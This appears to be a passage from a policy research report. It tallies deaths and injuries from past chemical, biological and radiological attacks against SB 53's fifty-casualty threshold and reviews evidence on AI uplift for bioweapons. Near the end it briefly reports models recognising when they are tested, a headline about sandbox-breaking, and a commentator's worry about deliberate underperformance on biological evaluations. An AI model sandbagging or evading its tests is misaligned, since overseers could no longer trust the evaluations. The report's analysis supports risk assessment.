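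Researchers have counted different numbers of chemical attacks in the GTD. *Chemical Warfare Agents in Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Pepper and colleagues, 2021) found 347 up to 2018. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* (DeLuca, Chai and colleagues, 2020) found 383 over a period one year shorter. The first count is probably lower because it leaves out doubtful cases. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found 353 after removing duplicates.

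The CBRN database has a larger discrepancy. At the end of 2022 it held 565 events from 1990 to 2020, with 980 deaths and 7,649 injuries. Binder's later count has 28 more events but only 546 deaths and at least 5,845 injuries. His figures cover only people whom the agents themselves killed or injured. The earlier total probably included people who died from explosions or gunfire in the same attacks, although corrections to old entries may also explain some of the difference. If other weapons explain the whole difference in deaths, they caused 44 per cent of the deaths in the earlier total.

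| Record | Years | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTD, all CBR attacks (Tin and colleagues) | 1970–2018 | 390 | 930 | 14,167 |
| GTD, biological attacks only | 1970–2018 | 31 | 9 | 806 |
| CBRN database, 2022 version | 1990–2020 | 565, including plots | 980 | 7,649 |
| CBRN database (Binder) | 1990–2024 | 593, including plots | 546 from the agents | at least 5,845 from the agents |
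| Criminal database (Binder) | mostly 2014–2023 | 71, including plots | 64 | at least 3,180 |

Even Binder's totals are incomplete. Public information is too limited to determine how many people the agent killed in 28 of the 284 attacks, or how many it injured in 38 of them.

### The nerve gas average

*Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019) reports a mean of 224 deaths per nerve gas incident, more than four times the threshold. This figure suggests that large death tolls are normal for nerve gas attacks.

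Nerve gas was used in 2.1 per cent of the 292 incidents, or six attacks, so the mean death toll per attack implies about 1,346 deaths in total. The Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks killed only about 20 people. The other four would have had to kill more than 1,300, and no nerve gas attack by a non-state actor has killed close to that many.

The likely explanation is the sarin attack on Ghouta, a group of suburbs of Damascus, in August 2013. Syrian opposition groups claimed about 1,300 deaths in the first days. The injury figures also fit this explanation. A mean of 1,622 injured across six attacks gives a total of about 9,700, of whom roughly 5,500 were in Tokyo. Most of the remaining 4,200 could be the 3,600 or so patients whom the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières reported after Ghouta. Santos and colleagues cite that report.

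Most outside investigators attribute the Ghouta attack to the Syrian government, so it does not belong in a database of non-state attacks. Tin and Pepper's group must have left it out, because they count only 921 deaths across all 347 chemical attacks. If Santos and colleagues recorded 1,300 deaths for Ghouta, the other five nerve gas attacks killed an average of about nine people.

The same study gives an average of 51 injuries for chemical attacks of all kinds, the smallest number that passes the casualty test. This average is also misleading, because it falls to about 18 without the six nerve gas attacks.

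### Non-state attacks with more than fifty deaths

Castro-Delgado and colleagues list the highest death toll from a single attack in the GTD for each kind of chemical. Three are above 50: 200 for an unclassified chemical, 65 for tear gas, and 60 for nerve agents and organophosphates, a chemical family that includes many pesticides. Other attacks may also have killed more than 50 people, since the list includes only the deadliest of each kind.

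Some of the table's figures are doubtful. It gives the unclassified group a mean of 0.47 deaths, which is impossible if one attack in that group killed 200 people and the whole study has only 353 attacks. The highest figures look more reliable than the averages, because the 200 deaths match Tin and Pepper's study and the highest injury figure for nerve agents, 5,500, matches the Tokyo attack.

The 200 people killed in Uganda in 2000 were followers of a cult, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God. Its leaders had predicted the end of the world and killed their followers when it did not come. Some died in a church fire, which the killers fed with a chemical, and others died in poisonings and other killings. No one has firmly identified a poison or established how many people it killed.

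The Uganda case passes the threshold on deaths if poison killed at least 51 of the 200 victims, about one in four. If most of them burned to death, it was arson, and a chemical that helps a fire spread is hardly a chemical weapon. It is also unclear which deaths the figure covers, because Tin and Pepper's group place them in Kasese District, but the church was in Kanungu, in a different district. The killings took place at several sites, so they might not count as a single incident. Uganda therefore possibly passes, but the evidence is weak.

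The deaths at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978 are a much clearer case, but they do not appear among the GTD's chemical attacks, where the highest toll for cyanide is 15. More than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American group, died there, nearly all from cyanide that their leader, Jim Jones, told them to take. About 300 were children, who could not have consented. Even if every adult death was a suicide, the children's deaths alone are about six times the threshold. The GTD includes Uganda, which is equally open to the objection that a leader who poisons his own followers is not carrying out an attack in the usual sense.

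The second-deadliest entry, with 65 deaths, is for tear gas. Tear gas rarely kills, so guns or bombs probably caused most of those deaths. The GTD can list several types of weapon for one attack, but it gives a single death toll for all of them. The nerve agent entry, with 60 deaths, is harder to judge because its category combines military nerve agents with farm chemicals. One cannot count either entry as passing fifty without knowing which attacks these were.

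In the 2022 version of the CBRN database, events in Cambodia killed an average of 12 people, the highest average among the ten countries with the most events. Binder lists 19 events there, which implies roughly 228 deaths. That total could include one massacre that killed more than 100 people, or come from many smaller attacks, none of which killed more than 50.

The GTD records 14 chemical attacks in all of Southeast Asia up to 2018, with 19 deaths in total, which makes a large chemical attack in Cambodia look less likely. Some of the gap may be due to Cambodia's insurgency in the 1990s, since the GTD omits many rebel attacks on soldiers. Conventional weapons may also have killed some of the victims. The high average is a reason to look at the individual events, but it does not establish that any of them passed fifty.

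**Iraq, 2007.** Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of truck bombings that released chlorine. The deadliest chlorine attack in the Global Terrorism Database killed 36 people, so none of these bombings passes fifty on deaths alone. On 16 March 2007, three of them in Anbar province killed two people and made about 350 ill. Counted as one coordinated operation, the three bombings would pass fifty if at least 49 of those made ill, about one in seven, were seriously injured.

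Explosions, rather than chlorine, seem to have caused most of the deaths across the campaign, and those deaths have to be left out when judging how dangerous the chemical was. The same problem arises outside Iraq, since DeLuca and colleagues found that attackers used explosives to deliver the chemical in 21 per cent of the GTD's chemical attacks. SB 53 might allow blast deaths to count, because it adds up all the harm from an incident, but the developer must also have materially contributed to that harm. A model that helped only with the chlorine would have contributed little to deaths that the bomb would have caused anyway.

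The number of attacks that pass fifty when serious injuries are counted is unknown. Castro-Delgado and colleagues' table lists at least seven chemical attacks that each injured more than 50 people, from 53 in a cyanide attack to 5,500 in Tokyo. The second-highest figure is 1,500, from a tear gas attack, and many of those people may have recovered within hours. Tokyo is the only one of the seven for which this report has casualty records detailed enough to check whether the serious injuries pass fifty.

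### Criminal poisonings

In September 2002, the owner of a snack shop near Nanjing, in eastern China, poisoned a competitor's food, killing about 40 people and making several hundred ill. The deaths alone fall just short of the fifty-person threshold, but about a dozen serious injuries among the survivors would bring the total past it. There were almost certainly that many, since hospitals treated hundreds of people for a poison that killed about 40.

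The Nanjing attack therefore passes the fifty-person threshold more convincingly than Matsumoto, and probably more convincingly than Tokyo if only severe cases count. It is missing from the CBRN database because the motive was commercial, and from START's criminal database because it happened too early.

Such cases appear to matter. The 48 attacks and attempted attacks in the criminal database injured at least 3,180 people, an average of 66, compared with about 21 for the 284 attacks in the main database. The comparison is rough because the criminal database is new and its compilers deliberately added noteworthy earlier events. But Binder also found 12 individuals who had each killed at least five people with CBRN agents, 203 people in all, and all 12 had criminal motives.

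Injury records for criminal attacks can be poor even after a conviction. A criminal group released an irritant chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. According to Binder, a lengthy trial produced no count of the people injured.

### Attacks by states

Governments have caused far more deaths. Iraq attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with a mixture of chemical agents in March 1988, and estimates of the dead usually range from about 3,200 to 5,000. Even the low end of that range is several times the number of deaths from chemical, biological and radiological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database over almost half a century.

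*Epidemiological findings of major chemical attacks in the Syrian war* (Rodriguez-Llanes, Guha-Sapir and colleagues, 2018) reports 923 deaths in Ghouta, lower than the early claims but 18 times the threshold. Its data come from the Violations Documentation Center, a Syrian monitoring group whose field reporters verify deaths one by one. It also reports at least 92 deaths from a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. *Responding to chemical weapons violations in Syria* gives at least 83 deaths and more than 293 injuries for the same attack, so either death count passes the threshold.

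Most Syrian attacks were much smaller. Even with aircraft and a stock of chemical weapons, the army rarely killed more than 50 people in one attack. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* reports 222 confirmed chemical attacks between March 2011 and November 2023, 217 by the government and five by the Islamic State group. Together they killed at least 1,514 people and injured more than 11,200. In the records that Rodriguez-Llanes and colleagues analysed, only Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun had killed more than 50 people each up to April 2017, and the next deadliest attack killed 33. In 2018 an attack on the town of Douma killed 43.

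A state can also pass the threshold without meaning to kill. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in gas to end the siege, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The authorities intended to incapacitate the militants and rescue the hostages, so one could dispute whether this was an attack.

These cases show how much harm chemical agents can do, but they are a poor guide to how often non-state actors would cause it. They still matter for SB 53, which could cover an attack by a foreign state.

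### Every case under four counts

The table applies each count to the real cases discussed so far, in order of date. The third and fourth columns include deaths and count each person once. "Fails" and "passes" refer to the current thresholds.

| Case | Deaths only | Severe injuries added | Hospital admissions added | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonestown, 1978 | more than 900: passes | passes | passes | no sign of large damage |
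| Oregon, 1984 | 0: fails | 2 documented: probably fails | at least 45: fails | fails |
| Goiânia, 1987 (accident) | 4: fails | 28 to 48: fails | 20: fails | almost certainly fails |
| Halabja, 1988 (state) | thousands: passes | passes | passes | no estimate |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | 8: fails | no count: probably fails | 65 or 66: passes | fails |
| Tokyo, 1995 | 14: fails | 54 to 67: passes | at least 121: passes | fails |
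| Moscow park, 1995 | 0: fails | 0: fails | 0: fails | fails |
| Uganda, 2000 | 200, unknown share from poison: unclear | unclear | unclear | no sign of large damage |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5: fails | at most 23: fails | at most 23: fails | about $320 million for cleaning: fails |
| Guangzhou, 2002 | 0: fails | 14 or 15: fails | no count | no sign of large damage |
| Nanjing, 2002 | about 40: fails | almost certainly passes | almost certainly passes | no sign of large damage |
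| Moscow theatre, 2002 (state) | about 130: passes | passes | passes | no estimate |
| Litvinenko, 2006 (probably state) | 1: fails | 3 to 11: fails | no full count: almost certainly fails | probably fails |
| Anbar, 16 March 2007 | 2: fails | no count | no count | no estimate |
| Ghouta, 2013 (state) | at least 923: passes | passes | passes | no estimate |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 (state) | at least 83: passes | passes | passes | no estimate |

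The two non-state cases that passed, or may have passed, fifty deaths are Jonestown and Uganda, and in both, leaders killed their own followers. No identified non-state attack on strangers passed fifty deaths. Counting the seriously injured along with the dead adds Tokyo and Nanjing, and counting hospital admissions adds Matsumoto.

On the most natural reading of SB 53, the dollar test adds no attacks to the list. So far, only modelled dirty-bomb attacks pass it by a wide margin.

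### Estimating how often large attacks happen

When few large attacks are on record, researchers can estimate their frequency by extrapolating from smaller ones. Terrorism deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most attacks kill few people or none and a handful account for most of the deaths.

Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch studied this pattern in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007). They found that, above a certain size, the death tolls of terrorist attacks worldwide fit a power law. In a power law, the probability density of an attack with *x* deaths falls in proportion to

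*x*^(−α),

where α, the exponent, sets how quickly large attacks become rare. Their estimates of α for deaths were close to 2.4 or 2.5. To find the share of attacks above a given size, one adds up the density from that size upwards, which reduces the exponent by one. Among attacks that kill at least 10 people, the share that kill at least 50 is therefore

(50 ÷ 10)^(−(α − 1)) = 5^(−(α − 1)).

If deaths per attack follow a power law with α = 2.5, about 9 per cent of attacks with at least 10 deaths would also reach 50 (5^(−1.5) ≈ 0.09). About 3 per cent would reach 100, so a threshold of 50 deaths would cover almost three times as many attacks as a threshold of 100.

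The result depends heavily on α. An exponent of 2 gives 20 per cent and an exponent of 3 gives 4 per cent. To estimate α from *n* attacks with at least 10 deaths each, one divides each death toll by 10, takes the natural logarithms and adds them up. If the sum is *L*, then

α ≈ 1 + *n* ÷ *L*,

with a standard error, a measure of the uncertainty, of about (α − 1) ÷ √*n*.

If there are 10 such attacks and the estimated exponent is 2.5, the standard error is about 0.47. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 1.55 to 3.45, so anywhere from 2 to 41 per cent of these attacks could reach 50 deaths. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 225 attacks with at least 10 deaths each. Binder's total of 546 deaths allows at most 54, and the real number must be lower because many of the 65 attacks known to have killed anyone killed only a few people.

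Rodriguez-Llanes and colleagues found five chemical attacks in Syria with at least 10 deaths, which killed 14, 22, 33, 92 and 923 people. A power law fitted to those tolls has an exponent of about 1.55 and predicts that 41 per cent of such attacks kill more than 50 people, close to the actual two out of five. Leaving out one attack, Ghouta, which killed 923, raises the exponent to about 1.88 and lowers the predicted share to 24 per cent.

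The same sensitivity explains why the nerve gas average was so misleading. When α is below 3, a power law has no finite variance, so one extreme attack can shift the average greatly, even among many ordinary ones. If α is 2 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite, and the average toll keeps rising as larger attacks enter the record.

More data like this would help only partly. The formula for the standard error assumes that attacks are independent, but Binder traces the main peaks in the CBRN database to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Researchers learn less from 20 attacks by one group with one chemical than from 20 attacks by different groups. The records also group tear gas attacks with sarin attacks, and some death tolls include people killed by bombs, so a curve fitted to all the records may describe bombings better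 than poisonings.

Borrowing Clauset and colleagues' exponent avoids the shortage of data, but the attacks they studied were mostly bombings and shootings. A bomb does nearly all its harm at once, within a limited area, whereas a contagious disease can spread from one victim to the next. The GTD contains no biological attack that started a large epidemic, so these records can't be used to estimate how often such an attack would pass fifty.

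## Why the death tolls were low and what AI could change

No identified CBR attack by a non-state actor on strangers has killed more than 50 people. Future tolls will probably stay low too if small groups will always struggle to use such weapons, or if hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale. But past tolls are a poor guide if the attackers lacked only knowledge that an AI model can now supply.

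The numbers alone can't settle this. The Global Terrorism Database lists 31 biological attacks up to 2018, and on the recorded figures none of them passed the casualty test. If every attack had the same independent chance *p* of passing, the chance that none of the 31 would pass is

(1 − *p*)^31.

This probability stays above 5 per cent as long as *p* is below about 9 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the record is compatible with as many as one biological attack in 11 killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That limit applies to future attacks only if the attackers resemble past ones.

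### A shortage of expertise

The simplest explanation is that people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the training to do it with a disease or a nerve agent. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, quotes David Manheim, the founder of a research group on long-term risks. He thinks terrorism of any kind is rare because most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have both deep biological expertise and the resources to use it.

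AI could increase the number of people with both the intent and the skill to kill many people, even if nobody became more violent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million would attempt mass killing and one in 10,000 has the necessary skill. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both, in a world of eight billion, is less than one. If AI spread the skill to one person in 100, that number would rise to about 80. The traits may not be independent, since people with scientific careers have more to lose.

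The best-known attackers don't fit this explanation well. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and a doctor among its leaders, and the Rajneeshees had a medical corporation with its own laboratory. If the Justice Department was right about Bruce Ivins, a professional anthrax researcher sent the 2001 letters. But these attackers may be well known because they had expertise, while people without it failed and left no record.

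Some specialists have also doubted that expertise is so scarce. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) recalls lecturing many times on the standard view that biological weapons are fairly easy to make. Someone in the audience almost always asked why, then, no large attack had happened, and he never found his own answer satisfactory.

### Hands-on skill and organisation

In the book that Adalja was reviewing, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues that knowledge of weapons is harder to pass on than people assume. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she found that a programme's success depended on intangible factors as well as on collecting the relevant information and expertise. The most important of these factors is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and by working with others, and can't fully write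 down.

Her book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It concludes that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however much a government invests. Pandora Report's *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (2016), another review of the book, stresses that a programme needs the right conditions inside and outside the organisation. These are especially hard for a secret group to create, because people pass on tacit knowledge by working closely together, and secrecy keeps them apart.

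The governments that struggled were trying to build reliable military weapons. A small group would probably do worse than they did, but a weapon that falls short of military standards might still seriously injure 51 people. The Rajneeshees made 751 people ill without the backing of a state.

Aum's biological programme is the main test of this explanation outside government. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) studied it in *Aum Shinrikyo*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, led the research, which included interviews with Aum members on death row. A second edition by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) focuses on the difficulties the group met.

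Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on the first edition, which he helped research in its early stages. He calls Aum's programme the most extensive known programme not run by a state. The group had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Between 1990 and 1993, members repeatedly released material they hoped would cause mass casualties. The releases seem to have harmed nobody, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves.

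Bleek thinks the programme had so many weaknesses that fixing any one of them would not have saved it. Several were organisational. Members had short attention spans and gave little thought to technical problems, and some of their other weapon ideas came from science fiction. Asahara seems to have directed the programme on a whim. In 1990, after the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the group expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Bleek concludes that bungling explains the failure about as well as the inherent difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be less inept.

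Poor organisation doesn't fully explain why Aum's biological attacks failed, because the same impatient leader also ordered sarin attacks that met the casualty threshold. At the launch of his report, Danzig attributed the difference to the skills involved. He said that biology requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The two programmes relied on different specialists, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that any help from AI would matter in different ways for chemical and biological weapons.

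Time also limits what a group can achieve. Aum kept trying after each failure, and Bleek argues that the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes emboldened it. In one case neighbours complained about a smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A group with a few more years might have learned from its mistakes. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a bibliography on unconventional weapons, notes that writers on opposite sides of the debate cite Aum. Sceptics point to how little the group achieved with its resources, but one can equally point to how long it was free to keep trying.

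### Limited aims

Some attackers, including the Rajneeshees, Litvinenko's killers and the Guangzhou scientist, did not want to kill many people. The sender of the anthrax letters chose a handful of recipients and, in the September letters, told them to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

This explanation accounts for several cases that fell below the threshold, but not for Aum or al-Qaeda in Iraq, which both wanted mass casualties. It is also reassuring only to the extent that attackers can control the harm they cause, and those in Oregon and in the anthrax mailings had poor control.

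People who do want mass casualties can usually choose guns and bombs, which they already know how to use. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research on how militants from Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria, used several AI chatbots for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices. The reported weapons work was conventional.

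### Luck and medical care

Doctors kept some death tolls down by reviving patients in Tokyo and by giving antibiotics to people exposed to the anthrax letters. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so saving a severely poisoned patient reduces the number of deaths but not the combined count, while preventing illness with medicine reduces both.

Good care therefore explains low death tolls better than it explains low combined counts. The effect of care also depends on hospital capacity. Tokyo had many hospitals, and most patients there had mild symptoms. The same number of severe cases could have led to more deaths in a town with one small hospital.

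Luck is harder to test as an explanation, because almost any attack could have turned out differently. But if the death tolls are heavy-tailed, as they are for terrorism in general, we should expect a short run of low tolls even when the danger is large. Someone who studied only the first dozen chemical attacks in Syria might well have concluded that such attacks kill a few people each, and would not have expected the much higher toll at Ghouta.

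### Plots that never reach a casualty count

A casualty count includes only plots that got far enough to hurt someone. More than half of the events in the CBRN database never got as far as an attempted attack, and nobody knows how many people they would have hurt.

The missing plots could bias the record in either direction. A large plot needs more people, money and time, which gives the police more chances to discover it. If they stop mainly large plots, the attacks that go ahead are smaller than the ones people wanted to carry out. But careless plotters are also easier to catch. If the police stop mainly them, those who succeed are more skilled than average, and the record makes attackers look more competent than they usually are. Aum does not fit the first possibility well, because it ran the largest known programme for years without the police stopping it.

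No database records the people who gave up before starting. Some would-be attackers were presumably put off by the difficulty and chose an easier weapon or did nothing. If AI makes the task seem easier, more of them may try, including many unskilled ones. The average toll could then fall even as the number of attacks with more than 50 casualties rises, so a low average wouldn't show that people are safer.

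AI companies can now see some activity that casualty records miss. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked accounts whose research could have supported biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days. The people in its published case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic could not tell whether any of them intended harm. Some or all of the 35 efforts may have been ordinary medical research, so they should not be counted as foiled attacks. Still, the cases suggest that trained users deserve as much attention as beginners.

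### Which constraints AI could loosen

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI could give people with a motive to attack the skill to do it. Transformer quotes his warning that a powerful model "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, disputes the sceptics' earlier reply that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would find. He told Transformer that asking a question and getting all the information together is starkly different from searching for the pieces oneself and probably failing.

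Advice of this kind most directly addresses a lack of knowledge. It may help less with practical skill, and it doesn't give a group a patient leader or change its aim. This suggests that AI would have made little difference to most past attacks.

| Case | Likely reasons for the low toll | What AI could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1984 | the attackers wanted people ill, not dead | very little, since the method worked |
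| Aum's biological releases, 1990–93 | lack of practical skill, poor organisation | some of the lack of knowledge, but not Asahara's decisions |
| Aum's sarin attacks, 1994–95 | haste in Tokyo, medical care | unclear, since the group had already produced a working weapon |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | few intended victims, early antibiotics | very little, if the sender was an expert |
| Litvinenko, 2006 | one intended victim | nothing |

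Several people who work on biological risk told The Irish Times that they worry about groups like Aum. Aum's biological programme is a better example for their argument than the subway attack they mentioned. The group had money, time and a wish to kill on a large scale, but the programme failed at least partly because its members didn't know how to do the work.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

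Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI gives beginners practical skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

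For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The researchers then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even lowered the success rate. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 per cent.

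Another sign of modest help was that, at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group had got that far. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits Ouagrham-Gormley's account, since a video can demonstrate a manual skill that is hard to describe in words.

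The trial is better evidence against a large effect in mid-2025 than against a modest one. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, almost three times the actual rate. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The study also leaves out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. These extra demands would make a real attack harder, but an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, colleagues to help, and more practice in getting good answers from a model. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model an image of their work.

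The results can't be extended to trained users, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Aum's virologist, trained in a neighbouring field, would have fallen somewhere between the participants and a specialist.

The trial can't show what later models do either, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Claude Opus 4 was among the models they tested. Anthropic said in its September 2026 report that Opus 4 and other older models could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of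 2026 models.

AI helps beginners much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people up to 13 hours to work on biosecurity-related problems. Beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a beginner using them. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because accuracy on written problems and success in a laboratory are different measures. Still, the contrast suggests that by early 2026 AI could make up for a lack of knowledge more than for a lack of practical skill.

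### What the developers report

AI companies publish their own tests of each major model in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, came out on 1 September. It separates help with known weapons from help with new ones:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, and to use them.
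- **CB-2:** the model can take the place of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it falls short of CB-2. The CB-1 finding is a precaution, because the company says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes that threshold. Anthropic had reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. CB-1 is the more relevant category for comparison with past attacks, because the attackers in Matsumoto, Tokyo, Oregon and Washington all used known agents.

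Experts who tested the model with its safeguards removed disagreed about how useful it was. Biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The model made overconfident plans and serious errors. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch these problems, while others did not. If that pattern is general, a model helps a partly trained person most and a complete beginner less.

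The finding on CB-2 rests largely on human judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the published evidence, notes that the finding depends mostly on exercises in which people tried to get useful help from the model. Anthropic also reworded the definition of CB-2 in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It now refers to world-leading expertise instead of helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems to set a higher bar, so "not CB-2" may not mean the same for every model.

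Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). According to its system card, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model did not reach CB-2 either. Graders estimated that the work teams did with it would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not said clearly what result would have crossed the threshold.

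OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same month. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both reached the company's High level for biological and chemical capability. High is one step below Critical, which both reached in cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz notes that scores fell slightly on the High-level biological tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level ones.

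OpenAI also tests practical work in a limited way. One test, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself. If automated laboratories become common, attackers might need less manual skill than Aum did. But a simulation can't show whether the model could do the same work in a real laboratory, where equipment fails and samples spoil.

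These findings all come from the developers, even where outside experts took part. A company has reasons to make its products look safe, but also to make them look powerful, and a cautious rating protects it if something goes wrong. There is some independent evidence about OpenAI's model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model "highly capable", with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

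The tests could also understate what models can do. Infobae reports that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 wrote that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Mowshowitz worries that a model might deliberately do worse in a biological test, though he offers no evidence that one has.

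### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

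Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial, then surveyed 65 of them again once the results were known. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Virologists overestimated the most, with a median of 40 per cent. After seeing the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

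The same forecasters would raise their median estimate of the risk to 0.7 per cent, a little more than double, if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. They did not expect such a result soon, and predicted that only 7 per cent of a group using AI would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. But they made these predictions before the models of late 2026 existed, and their recent forecast for the trial had been too high.

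*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combined past cases with expert opinion. It estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also did well in a study of attack planning. Another version of the report gives a rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. Reviewers considered all such forecasts highly uncertain.

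None of these forecasts estimates the chance of an attack that passes the threshold of 50. They concern events at least 2,000 times as deadly, and the two surveys include accidents, such as a leak from a laboratory, as well as attacks. Nor do they simply extend the record of past attacks. If deaths followed the power law that fits terrorism in general, with an exponent of 2.5, attacks with at least 50 deaths would outnumber those with at least 100,000 by

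(100,000 ÷ 50)^1.5 ≈ 89,000 to one.

A yearly risk of 0.2 per cent at the higher figure would then imply about 180 attacks a year with 50 or more deaths, which is absurd. The forecasters must be assuming that epidemics do not follow that power law. That assumption is reasonable, but no past attack can confirm it.

### Two opposite conclusions from the same record

Some people could conclude from the low death tolls that the threshold of 50 is too high, because past attacks didn't reach it. Others could argue that those attacks fell short because the attackers lacked skill that AI now supplies, so the threshold suits future attacks.

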